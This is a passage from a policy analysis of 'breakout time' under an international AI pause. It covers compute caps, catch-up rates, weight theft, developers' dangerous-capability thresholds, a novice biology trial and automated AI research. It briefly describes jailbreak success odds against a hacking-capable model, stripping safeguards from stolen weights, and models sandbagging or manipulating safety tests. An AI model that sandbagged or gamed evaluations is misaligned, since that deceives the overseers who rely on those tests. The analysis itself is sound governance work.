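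A violator would therefore gain very little by passing such a cap. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and a state could legally keep using them. Training another model slightly above the cap would break the agreement and might produce a worse model than the ones the state already had.

### A forbidden run on 100,000 chips

Suppose a state has 100,000 H100-equivalents that can work on one training run. At 40% of top speed, as in the earlier examples, each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and together they perform about 4 × 10^19. The run would pass a cap of 10^24 FLOP after about 25,000 seconds, or seven hours.

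The time needed to match the old frontier depends on which model is used as the benchmark. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This was the largest published estimate as of September 2025. The same chips would need about 145 days to repeat that run.

| Amount of training | FLOP | With 10,000 chips | With 100,000 chips |
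|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's threshold for monitoring | 10^22 | 42 minutes | 4 minutes |
| MIRI's limit on further training of old models | 10^23 | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| MIRI's cap | 10^24 | 3 days | 7 hours |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10^24 | 17 days | 40 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 6 months | 19 days |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 4 years | 145 days |

The 145 days is how long it would take to repeat one very large training run from 2025. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, and it gives none for stronger models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Outsiders can't do the same calculation for the best models of 2026 with any confidence.

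A violator that wants to hide has to accept a slower training run. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. With 1,000 chips, the Grok 4 run would take 40 years. A state in a hurry would therefore probably use data centres that other states already know about, and either expel the monitors or deceive them.

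The calculation starts when the chips start training, but breakout time starts with the violation. Before the run, the violator may have to remove monitoring equipment, connect the chips, prepare its software and collect data. During the run, chips fail and engineers sometimes have to go back to an earlier version of the model. After the run, developers teach the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Published compute figures often leave out this stage, called post-training. If preparation took 60 days, failures added 30, and post-training and tests took another 60 (all invented numbers), the violator would match the frontier after 295 days. It would pass the cap after 60 days and seven hours, nearly all of it preparation.

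The 145-day estimate could also be too long. MIRI's estimate for 16 chips assumes 50% utilisation and a less precise number format, in which an H100 works about twice as fast. On those assumptions, 100,000 chips would repeat the Grok 4 run in about 58 days.

### What counts as a match

Companies often finish a model months before they release it. According to Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. If a pause had begun between those dates, a violator that matched the best public model would still have been behind OpenAI, and OpenAI could have passed the public frontier by using o3, without any forbidden training. An agreement that refers to "the frontier" has to specify whether it includes unreleased models. If it does, inspectors need access to those models to know what the frontier is.

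Equal compute doesn't produce equal models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Grok 4 scores 147.4, and Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released about half a year later, scores 148.2. The difference is well within the margin of error, but Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over 1% of the figure for Grok 4. GPT-4, from March 2023, took more than three times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scores only 126. A violator that knew how Moonshot trained its model could match Grok 4's score with 40 hours of computation instead of 145 days.

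A model that matches the old frontier on an index may not match it in practical use either, because developers can train for the benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* compares models that anyone can download with the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The downloadable models are 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. The post suggests, without much data, that they are even further behind on real work. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, similarly suggests that a popular index by the testing company Artificial Analysis may not represent the true frontier well.

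The three meanings give different dates for the same violation. A state could match the old frontier on an index in the first week, on practical tasks some months later, and in compute only after that. Compute is the easiest to verify from outside. Performance on private tests is closer to what governments care about, but they would need to obtain the violator's model to measure it. Capability tests also have their own problems.

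### A target that gets closer

During a pause the old frontier stays fixed, but the compute needed to reach it can keep falling as people find better methods and data. If training efficiency improves threefold each year, a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the start of the pause takes a ninth of that two years later, and the run shortens from 145 days to about 16. At the start of the pause, a coalition that needs three and a half months to carry out a prepared response would have more than five weeks to discover the run. Two years later, its response would come too late even if it discovered the run on the first day.

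Passing the cap still takes seven hours, because the cap is a fixed amount of compute, but the quality of the model a developer can make without exceeding it changes. The table shows both effects for several rates of improvement, including 6x, which falls between the published estimates.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | The 145-day run after two years | When a run of 10^24 FLOP matches Grok 4 |
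|---|---|---|
| None | 145 days | Never |
| 3x | 16 days | After 5.7 years |
| 6x | 4 days | After 3.5 years |
| 10x | 35 hours | After 2.7 years |
| 16x | 14 hours | After 2.2 years |
| 60x | 1 hour | After 1.5 years |

After the date in the last column, a developer could match the old frontier without exceeding the cap, although inspectors would still have to approve the run. The true dates are probably earlier, because Grok 4 took far more compute than its capability required. Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than six times the cap, and even if the compute required fell by only 3x a year, a developer could match it within the cap in about 19 months.

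The estimates differ partly because researchers have measured different things. The 3x figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calls the canonical one. The study covers 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the main training run before post-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly 3x to 4x. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and another is based on the falling price of using AI models.

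MIRI's 2025 post estimates the speed of catch-up, meaning how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls after someone first reaches it. For each capability level, it plots the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with the least compute so far, and fits a line through them. The median fall is 16x a year, and an average weighted toward the better-documented levels is about 60x. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a violator trying to match the old frontier, because the violator is a follower. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know that the goal is possible and can learn from the leader's models.

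The evidence for such high rates is weak, though. Estimates for individual capability levels ranged from 2x to almost 30,000x a year, and some were based on only two or three models. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic argued that a few wastefully trained models had inflated the result. The critic withdrew that objection after a recalculation without two of those models still gave an average of 44x and a median of 16x, but other objections remained. Newer models may do well partly because their developers trained them for the benchmarks, and many use more compute while answering, which isn't included in training compute. The post's overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2x and 200x.

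The post also compares two models by the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, released seven and a half months later, did better with about a tenth of the compute, which corresponds to an efficiency gain of roughly 40x a year. This is only one pair of models, but both come from the same developer and the estimate doesn't rely on a fitted line.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10x a year, counting post-training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". A planner estimating how fast a follower could have caught up in recent years should probably assume something like 10x to 20x a year rather than 3x, but couldn't rule out either.

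### Progress under a research ban

These rates come from years when thousands of people worked openly on better AI. MIRI's draft would restrict such research, because a compute cap alone gets weaker every year. Training runs above the monitoring threshold could use only approved techniques. How much this would slow the fall in required compute depends on where past gains came from, and nobody has measured progress under a ban.

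A ban should work best against new training methods. If it halved the yearly improvement from 3x to 1.5x, the 145-day run would still take about 64 days after two years. But experiments below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval, and a single discovery can greatly reduce the compute needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2. A secret discovery of that size would shorten the 145-day run to about 20 days.

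Epoch AI thinks most of the recent gains may have come from better data rather than better algorithms. The draft includes selecting and generating training data among the methods it can restrict, but a state could do much of this work without a large cluster, and inspectors would find it harder to notice than a training run.

Followers can also save compute through distillation, in which developers train a new model on the outputs of an existing one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Distillation needs no new discovery, and the old frontier models would stay in legal use throughout the pause. A violator could collect their outputs while appearing to do ordinary work, then train on them later. A research ban would therefore slow a state copying the old frontier less than one trying to go beyond it.

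Some methods also give their full benefit only in large runs. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer needed 6 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16. If much of the past progress came from using a few such methods in ever larger runs, progress should slow when nobody may train large models. But the remaining progress would also be harder to monitor, because a method that looked unimpressive in small legal experiments could be much more valuable in a violator's first large run.

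### Violators that already have the weights

A state that has a frontier model's weights can match the frontier without training anything. The companies that trained the best models before the pause would still have them, and MIRI's draft lets the companies keep using those models. For the United States, the breakout time to the old frontier would be zero from the day the agreement began.

A state could match the old frontier almost as quickly by stealing a model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and an ordinary fast connection of one gigabit a second can transfer that in about four and a half hours. Breaking in takes longer, but a state could do that before the agreement and use the copy years later. Monitors who watched only training runs would detect neither the theft nor the use of the copy.

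Anybody can download the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can withdraw them once they are released. Open-weight models have stayed fairly close to the best closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

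Estimates of the lag are somewhat higher for hacking, where a lag gives defenders time to prepare. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier on short tasks, and seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI warns that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, an American government body that also tests AI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" in hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the newer GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months.

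In May 2026 Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). His estimate could still be right, because general benchmarks and hacking tests measure different things, and the measured gap depends heavily on which test is used.

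Other states can use these lags to estimate how good a model a violator could start from, but not how long it would take to catch up. A lag of six months means that today's best open model is about as good as the best closed model of six months ago. If every developer stopped today, any state could download that open model, but it would have to close the remaining gap with its own training. That might take less than six months if the state had more computing power than the companies that make open models. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). It might also take longer, because a pause would stop the flow of new results and new models to copy.

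Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too, they think the next country would probably take a couple of years.

### An alarm or a deadline

These endpoints are the easiest to measure of those proposed for AI. Inspectors can count chips, estimate their speed and work out the earliest date a run could reach a given number of FLOP. Governments could also agree in advance on which number matters, which nobody had done for START. It is still disputed whether other states have to stop the violator before it reaches these endpoints.

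One argument for treating the old frontier as the deadline is that nobody knows how far beyond it the serious dangers begin. The old frontier is the highest level of AI that people have had some experience with. A violator that reached it would have no reason to stop there, and in the example it could double the compute of its run by continuing for another 145 days. A government that waited for clearer evidence of danger might have no time left to respond.

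A model at the old frontier could also be more dangerous in a violator's hands than it was before the pause. Companies that run closed models can monitor their users, block some requests and withdraw access. A violator with its own copy could remove the safeguards, as anyone can with an open-weight model. If the best models from before the pause were already good at finding ways into computer networks, a state that had never had such a model would gain an important capability by matching them.

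However, the world had lived with those models before the agreement, and several companies and governments would still have them, so a laggard that caught up would only reach parity. A run just over 10^24 FLOP also seems unlikely to be militarily significant in Nitze's sense. The old frontier can't serve as a deadline for a state that already has it, such as the United States, because the deadline would have passed before anyone broke the agreement.

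A deadline of a few hours at the cap would be just as impractical. Governments would have to rely on automatic penalties or make sure that nobody could start a large run. Scher and colleagues considered the second option and wrote that if states dismantled the existing chips and the factories that supply them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to leave the chips in place to preserve the benefits of current AI, and they accept that this makes breakout faster. Their draft defines breakout as an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone can stop it, and superintelligence is well beyond both the cap and the old frontier.

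The objections to the cap as an endpoint are stronger than those to the old frontier. Passing the cap is good evidence of a violation and should trigger a response that governments have prepared in advance, but they can't expect to complete that response before a state passes the cap. Matching the old frontier is a reasonable deadline for a country that starts well behind and has neither good open-weight models nor stolen ones, though fewer countries fit that description every year. For a state that already has the best models from before the pause, breakout has to be measured to a later endpoint, something the state doesn't have yet.

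## A named dangerous capability as the endpoint

A government that joins an AI pause will usually have particular dangers in mind, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or breaks into a power grid. States could name one of these capabilities as the endpoint. Breakout time would then run until the violator had a model with that capability, however much compute it took.

This endpoint works for both a leading state and a laggard, provided neither has the capability yet. It is also closer to what people fear than a number of FLOP. But a microbiology textbook arguably "can help to make a biological weapon", so states would need a far more exact definition of the capability before they could say when a state had reached it.

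### What a definition has to specify

A usable definition of a dangerous capability starts by specifying the task. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding what safeguards a dangerous model needs, divides making a biological weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A model could be excellent at ideation but useless for magnification.

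The user's skill also matters, as does what they could have done without the model. The same model might turn a beginner into a competent technician but give a professional no new information.

The required reliability depends on how many times an attacker can try. A model that breaks into a network in one attempt out of twenty is of little use to someone who will be caught after the first failure. If the attacker can make sixty independent attempts unnoticed, the chance of at least one success is about 95%.

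Since a violator with its own copy of a model could remove the safeguards, a definition meant for breakout should be based on what the model can do without them. OpenAI already tests versions of its models that almost never refuse dangerous requests.

The states would also have to agree on a test and on who runs it. A company that tests its own model has full access, but it also has a commercial interest in the result. Foreign inspectors would be more independent, but a violator would be unlikely to let them in. Unless other states obtained a copy of the model, they would have to infer its abilities from its compute, intelligence reports or the damage it did.

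### The developers' definitions

The AI companies have written the most detailed definitions so far. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company's reports on individual models call CB-1 and CB-2.

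| Threshold | User | What the model can do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not specified | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Existing bottlenecks |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Nobody, or someone who only sets a broad goal | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets | None given |
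| OpenAI, biology, High | A novice with a basic technical background | Give meaningful help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Enable the expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the engineering or synthesis of a threat using connected equipment | None given |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, say, an undergraduate science degree | Significantly help them to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None given |
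| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replace one of the few hundred leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 |

Both companies also have thresholds for AI that automates AI research, which would make a separate endpoint.

The definitions are fairly clear about users and tasks, but none of the six gives a success rate. OpenAI's two cyber levels also differ mainly in degree. OpenAI's plainer description of High includes models that can develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems". A zero-day exploit is a way to break in using a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Critical also involves zero-day exploits, but in many well-defended systems and without human help. A model could move from High to Critical by doing more of the same work with less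 supervision, and honest testers could disagree about when it had done so.

Neither company leaves the decision to a fixed test. OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, but an internal advisory group then makes a broader judgement, and the company's leaders can reject its recommendations. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will be decisive. That flexibility is reasonable for a company that revises its policy every few months, but under a treaty, a state accused of a violation could use it to prolong a dispute over the finding until its engineers had finished their work.

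A developer can also change its own threshold. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised its definition of novel weapons production "to better track the threat model of concern". The previous version covered models that significantly helped people seeking such weapons, while the new one covers only models that can replace scarce human expertise. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called this a strictly harder threshold to pass and a weakening of the policy. He objected that it treats the shortage of leading specialists as the only bottleneck that counts. A similar change to a treaty's endpoint would lengthen the measured breakout time without slowing any violator.

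### Capabilities that already exist

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had given that rating. In tests described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into a working attack. When the browser opened a prepared file, the attack escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. Astra also found several flaws in an operating system and used them to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

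In biology, Anthropic's models have reached only the lower of its two thresholds. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and it later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections. In June it had also judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but it called that judgement much less clear than for earlier models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

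If an agreement made today named CB-1 or Critical cyber capability as its endpoint, at least one country would have passed that endpoint before the agreement began. Breakout time would then be the time a state needs to obtain a model with that capability or unlock one it already has.

Unlocking a restricted capability does not require a large training run. Anthropic (2026) described Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. OpenAI said it would offer Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and give other users a more restricted version. A government that could give orders to such a company might have the unrestricted version within days.

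Ordinary users would have to get around the restrictions. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made twenty independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, the chance that at least one would succeed is 83%. This overstates the attacker's chance of success, because real attempts are not independent and the attacker would still face OpenAI's filters and account monitoring.

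A state without such a company could steal the weights, or use an open-weight model once one became good enough. The best open-weight models were recently four to seven months behind in hacking. To guard against theft, Anthropic recommends that developers of CB-2 models have security that would hold even against well-resourced attackers. It presents this as a goal for the whole industry and does not promise to meet it alone. For a capability that already exists, this kind of security lengthens breakout time more than a compute cap does.

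States that want to measure breakout from the start of a forbidden run therefore have to name a capability threshold that no model has reached yet, such as CB-2 or OpenAI's Critical level in biology. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to reach either one.

### Finding out too late

Developers learn what a model can do only by testing it, so they may be unable to date a new capability exactly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. The announcement followed tests from "the past few days", and OpenAI had reached that conclusion only the night before. It needed another 25 days to decide that Astra was Critical. Astra presumably had most of its hacking ability before OpenAI reached either conclusion, so even a developer with complete access could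 not have said on which day the model reached the endpoint.

Scores can also change quickly between tests. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives results from a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and had one at Critical by 1 September. An inspector who tested its models every January would have found none at High in 2026 and one at Critical on the next visit. The UK's AI Security Institute also saw large jumps in its hacking tests in April 2026, when two closed models pulled ahead.

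A single test can easily understate what a model can do. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. If a model succeeds in 20% of independent attempts and the tester can recognise a success, taking the best of ten attempts raises the success rate to 89%. OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

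The model may also distort the result. OpenAI's framework covers "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a safety test than it would in real use. Anthropic warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

A violator might reach the endpoint without a large forbidden training run. It could take a legal model, give it specialised post-training, connect it to hacking tools or laboratory equipment, and give it more computing time on each problem. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. MIRI's draft agreement limits further training of old models, but it is unclear whether the limit is low enough to prevent this.

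Tests can also overstate ability. A model may do well on a benchmark because it saw the problems during training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected this had happened and built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unknown flaws. The second test supported the first. Good test scores have been a poorer guide in biology, where people have to carry out the work by hand.

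### The biology trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading summer 2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

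The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its published genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received safety training but no laboratory instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff assessing the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

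The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

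Computer-based tests give a very different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The assisted novices beat experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, and the models alone often did better than the assisted novices. The two studies used different tasks, and answering correctly is not the same as producing a virus, so 4.16 and 1.4 are not directly comparable. Still, a treaty that relied on the computer tests could easily have led to a declaration of a dangerous capability that the laboratory trial did not confirm.

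The trial doesn't show that the models were harmless either. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. The researchers caution that their results are not a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill in using them have continued to improve. But they also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

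Almost eight months passed between the first session and the paper. A government running a secret trial could skip publication, but it would still need weeks of laboratory work, and more people to get a clear answer. Testing for CB-2 is harder still, because the question is whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. In an outside review of the published evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that Anthropic's finding that the model was below CB-2 depended heavily on labour-intensive tests with people. A government that waited for that kind of proof could use up all its warning time.

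### From capability to harm

Once a model has the dangerous capability, the violator still has to use it. Hacking could take hours, since Astra produced working attacks during the tests and nobody can repair a flaw they don't know about. A biological weapon would take longer, because someone has to obtain materials, grow the agent and find a way to spread it.

The named capability also has to be useful to the violator. CB-1 and OpenAI's High level in biology describe help for people with basic training, but a government can hire experts. If a state trained such a model, other states would have more reason to fear that it might leak or be passed to a terrorist group than that the state would use it. CB-2 and Critical cyber capability, however, could strengthen the state itself.

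Counter-build, in which other states train a comparable model, might deter an attack, but it would not undo deaths from an epidemic or recover stolen data. It helps most in cybersecurity, where defenders can use a strong model to find and fix flaws before an attacker exploits them. OpenAI plans to give defenders access to Astra for this reason. In biology, the attacker may keep the advantage. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities" for one of its weapons thresholds.

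The responses that directly reduce the harm are therefore defensive, and many of them are slow. Software makers can write a patch within days, but hospitals and power companies have to install it, and some industrial machines can't accept patches at all. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they request. Screening would hinder a real attacker at a step the biology trial left out, since Hong and colleagues gave participants their DNA fragments.

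Defenders have until the harm occurs, which may be some time after the model is ready. A defensive response is in time if

detection delay + response time < breakout time + time from capability to harm.

The table uses this rule to show how much breakout time each defence needs, assuming that harm follows a new hacking capability immediately and a new biological one after six months. The six-month delay and the response times are rough assumptions.

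| Defence | Response time | Breakout time needed if others detect the violation at once | Breakout time needed if detection takes five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching one known flaw | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 5.5 months |
| Checking and repairing the most important networks | 6 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| Replacing industrial equipment that can't be patched | 24 months | 24 months | 29 months |
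| Making DNA suppliers screen all orders | 12 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| Stockpiling masks and other protective equipment | 18 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Stockpiling medicines and vaccines for known diseases | 24 months | 18 months | 23 months |

Other states could not develop a vaccine against a new virus that only the violator has seen, however long the breakout time. Even after scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, regulators in several countries did not authorise the first thoroughly tested vaccines until that December, which was exceptionally fast. Before an outbreak, governments could prepare only general defences, such as protective equipment and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine.

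Other states may not know which defence they need, because a forbidden training run looks much the same from outside whether the model will be good at hacking, biology or both. They would have to work on several defences at once.

In the earlier worked example, the violator reached the named capability after 14 months, and other states found out after five. On the table's assumptions, those states could then finish patching, repair their most important networks and have DNA screening in place, but they could not finish the rest in time. They would have had to start replacing the industrial equipment ten months before the violation began and stockpiling the medicines and vaccines four months before it.

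## Automated AI research as the endpoint

Training a model to break into networks gives a state one dangerous capability, but AI that can do AI research might help it gain many others sooner, because each better model would help to build the next. Some people would therefore measure breakout to the point when AI systems improve AI with little or no human labour. They argue that other states would have far less time to act after that point than before it.

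The idea has support inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. IFP, an American think tank, interpreted the letter as relying partly on the claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research. It judged that claim uncertain but backed by evidence. It found much less evidence about how much automation would speed up AI progress, and the size of that speedup matters more for breakout.

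### From writing code to replacing researchers

People use "automated AI research" to mean several different things. The least demanding meaning is AI that writes most of a company's code while people choose the experiments and interpret the results. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of a project programming. If AI did all of that instantly, the other 60% would take as long as before, and the project would finish only about 1.7 times as fast.

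The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, uses a stricter milestone called the "automated coder", which hapticpaper's *AI Futures Model* (2026) explains as the full automation of software engineering. The group previously used the "superhuman coder", which its *Takeoff Forecast* defines as AI that can do the job of the best human coder on AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Gan's model of the shrinking response window also uses milestones of this kind.

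AI can also carry out research tasks under human direction. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The term means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. But a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

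To replace researchers, AI would also need what IFP calls research taste, the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. Taste matters most when chips are scarce, because a researcher whose experiments succeed twice as often needs to run half as many. OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The AI Futures Project's equivalent is the "superhuman AI researcher", which can do the job of the best human researcher, but faster and in many copies.

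Even full automation of AI research would not guarantee that each system speeds up work on the next by enough to keep progress accelerating. Anthropic's measure is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, so that each year brings what used to take two, regardless of how much of the work AI does. A company could automate all its research and still miss this mark because it had too few chips. It could also reach the mark and then continue at twice the old speed without accelerating further.

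### What the companies report

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had led. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress.

The two findings are compatible. If AI took over 26% of the work and did it instantly, while people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. On the same simple assumptions, AI would have to take over half the work to double the pace. The true effect could be smaller, because supervising AI takes time, or larger, because AI may also do useful work that nobody would otherwise have done.

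In a September 2026 paper, Cunningham and others similarly judged the feedback from AI into AI research "not currently strong enough" to sustain acceleration.

The abilities that would make the loop stronger are improving quickly, though. IFP describes a long-running test in which Anthropic's models now do much better than people at speeding up the training of an AI model, given the same amount of time. In a more open-ended project on an unsolved AI safety problem, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar five to seven days. Two people are a very small comparison group, and Anthropic ran both experiments itself.

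IFP also cites evidence that the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles about every seven months. That is the long-run rate, but METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, reported in January 2026 that the doubling time since 2024 had been 89 days.

Measurements differ on whether overall AI progress has accelerated. IFP reports that Anthropic's benchmarks suggest its Mythos models began a steeper trend. Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Epoch AI's result deserves more weight as a check on companies' claims, but Epoch AI would be slow to notice an acceleration confined to models a company used internally.

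### Does progress speed up?

The argument for measuring breakout to automated AI research is that progress speeds up once AI does the research, which shortens the warning time for every later endpoint. On this view, other states have to complete their response before AI does the research.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that soon after developers automate AI research, they will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Those researchers could improve software (training methods, data and model design) without waiting for more chips. If the improvements kept coming faster, the result would be what Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion.

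An obvious objection is that research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. A simple model shows how much harder it would have to get. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes *k* times as much research effort as the one before. Each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. The next doubling then takes *k*/2 times as long. If the first one takes six months, the next three follow this pattern:

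| Effort needed for each doubling, compared with the last | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | 2.5 months | 16 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| 3 times | 6 months | 9 months | 13.5 months | 20 months | 49 months |

Research gets harder in all three rows, but progress still accelerates in the first. Diminishing returns stop the acceleration only if each doubling takes at least twice the effort of the last. In the first row, the model gives an unlimited number of doublings within two years. That is impossible, so something outside the model would have to end the acceleration. The debate is about how far the acceleration would go before that happened.

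The model also assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, which may not be true because AI researchers have to test their ideas on chips. Consider a 12-month project with eight months of thinking and programming and four months of waiting for experiments to finish. Researchers who thought and programmed ten times as fast would complete it in 4.8 months, or 2.5 times as fast overall, and even infinitely fast researchers would need four months.

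Better software can ease this limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs, and good researchers can learn more from small experiments. But small experiments can also be misleading, because some methods, such as the transformer, show their full benefit only in larger runs.

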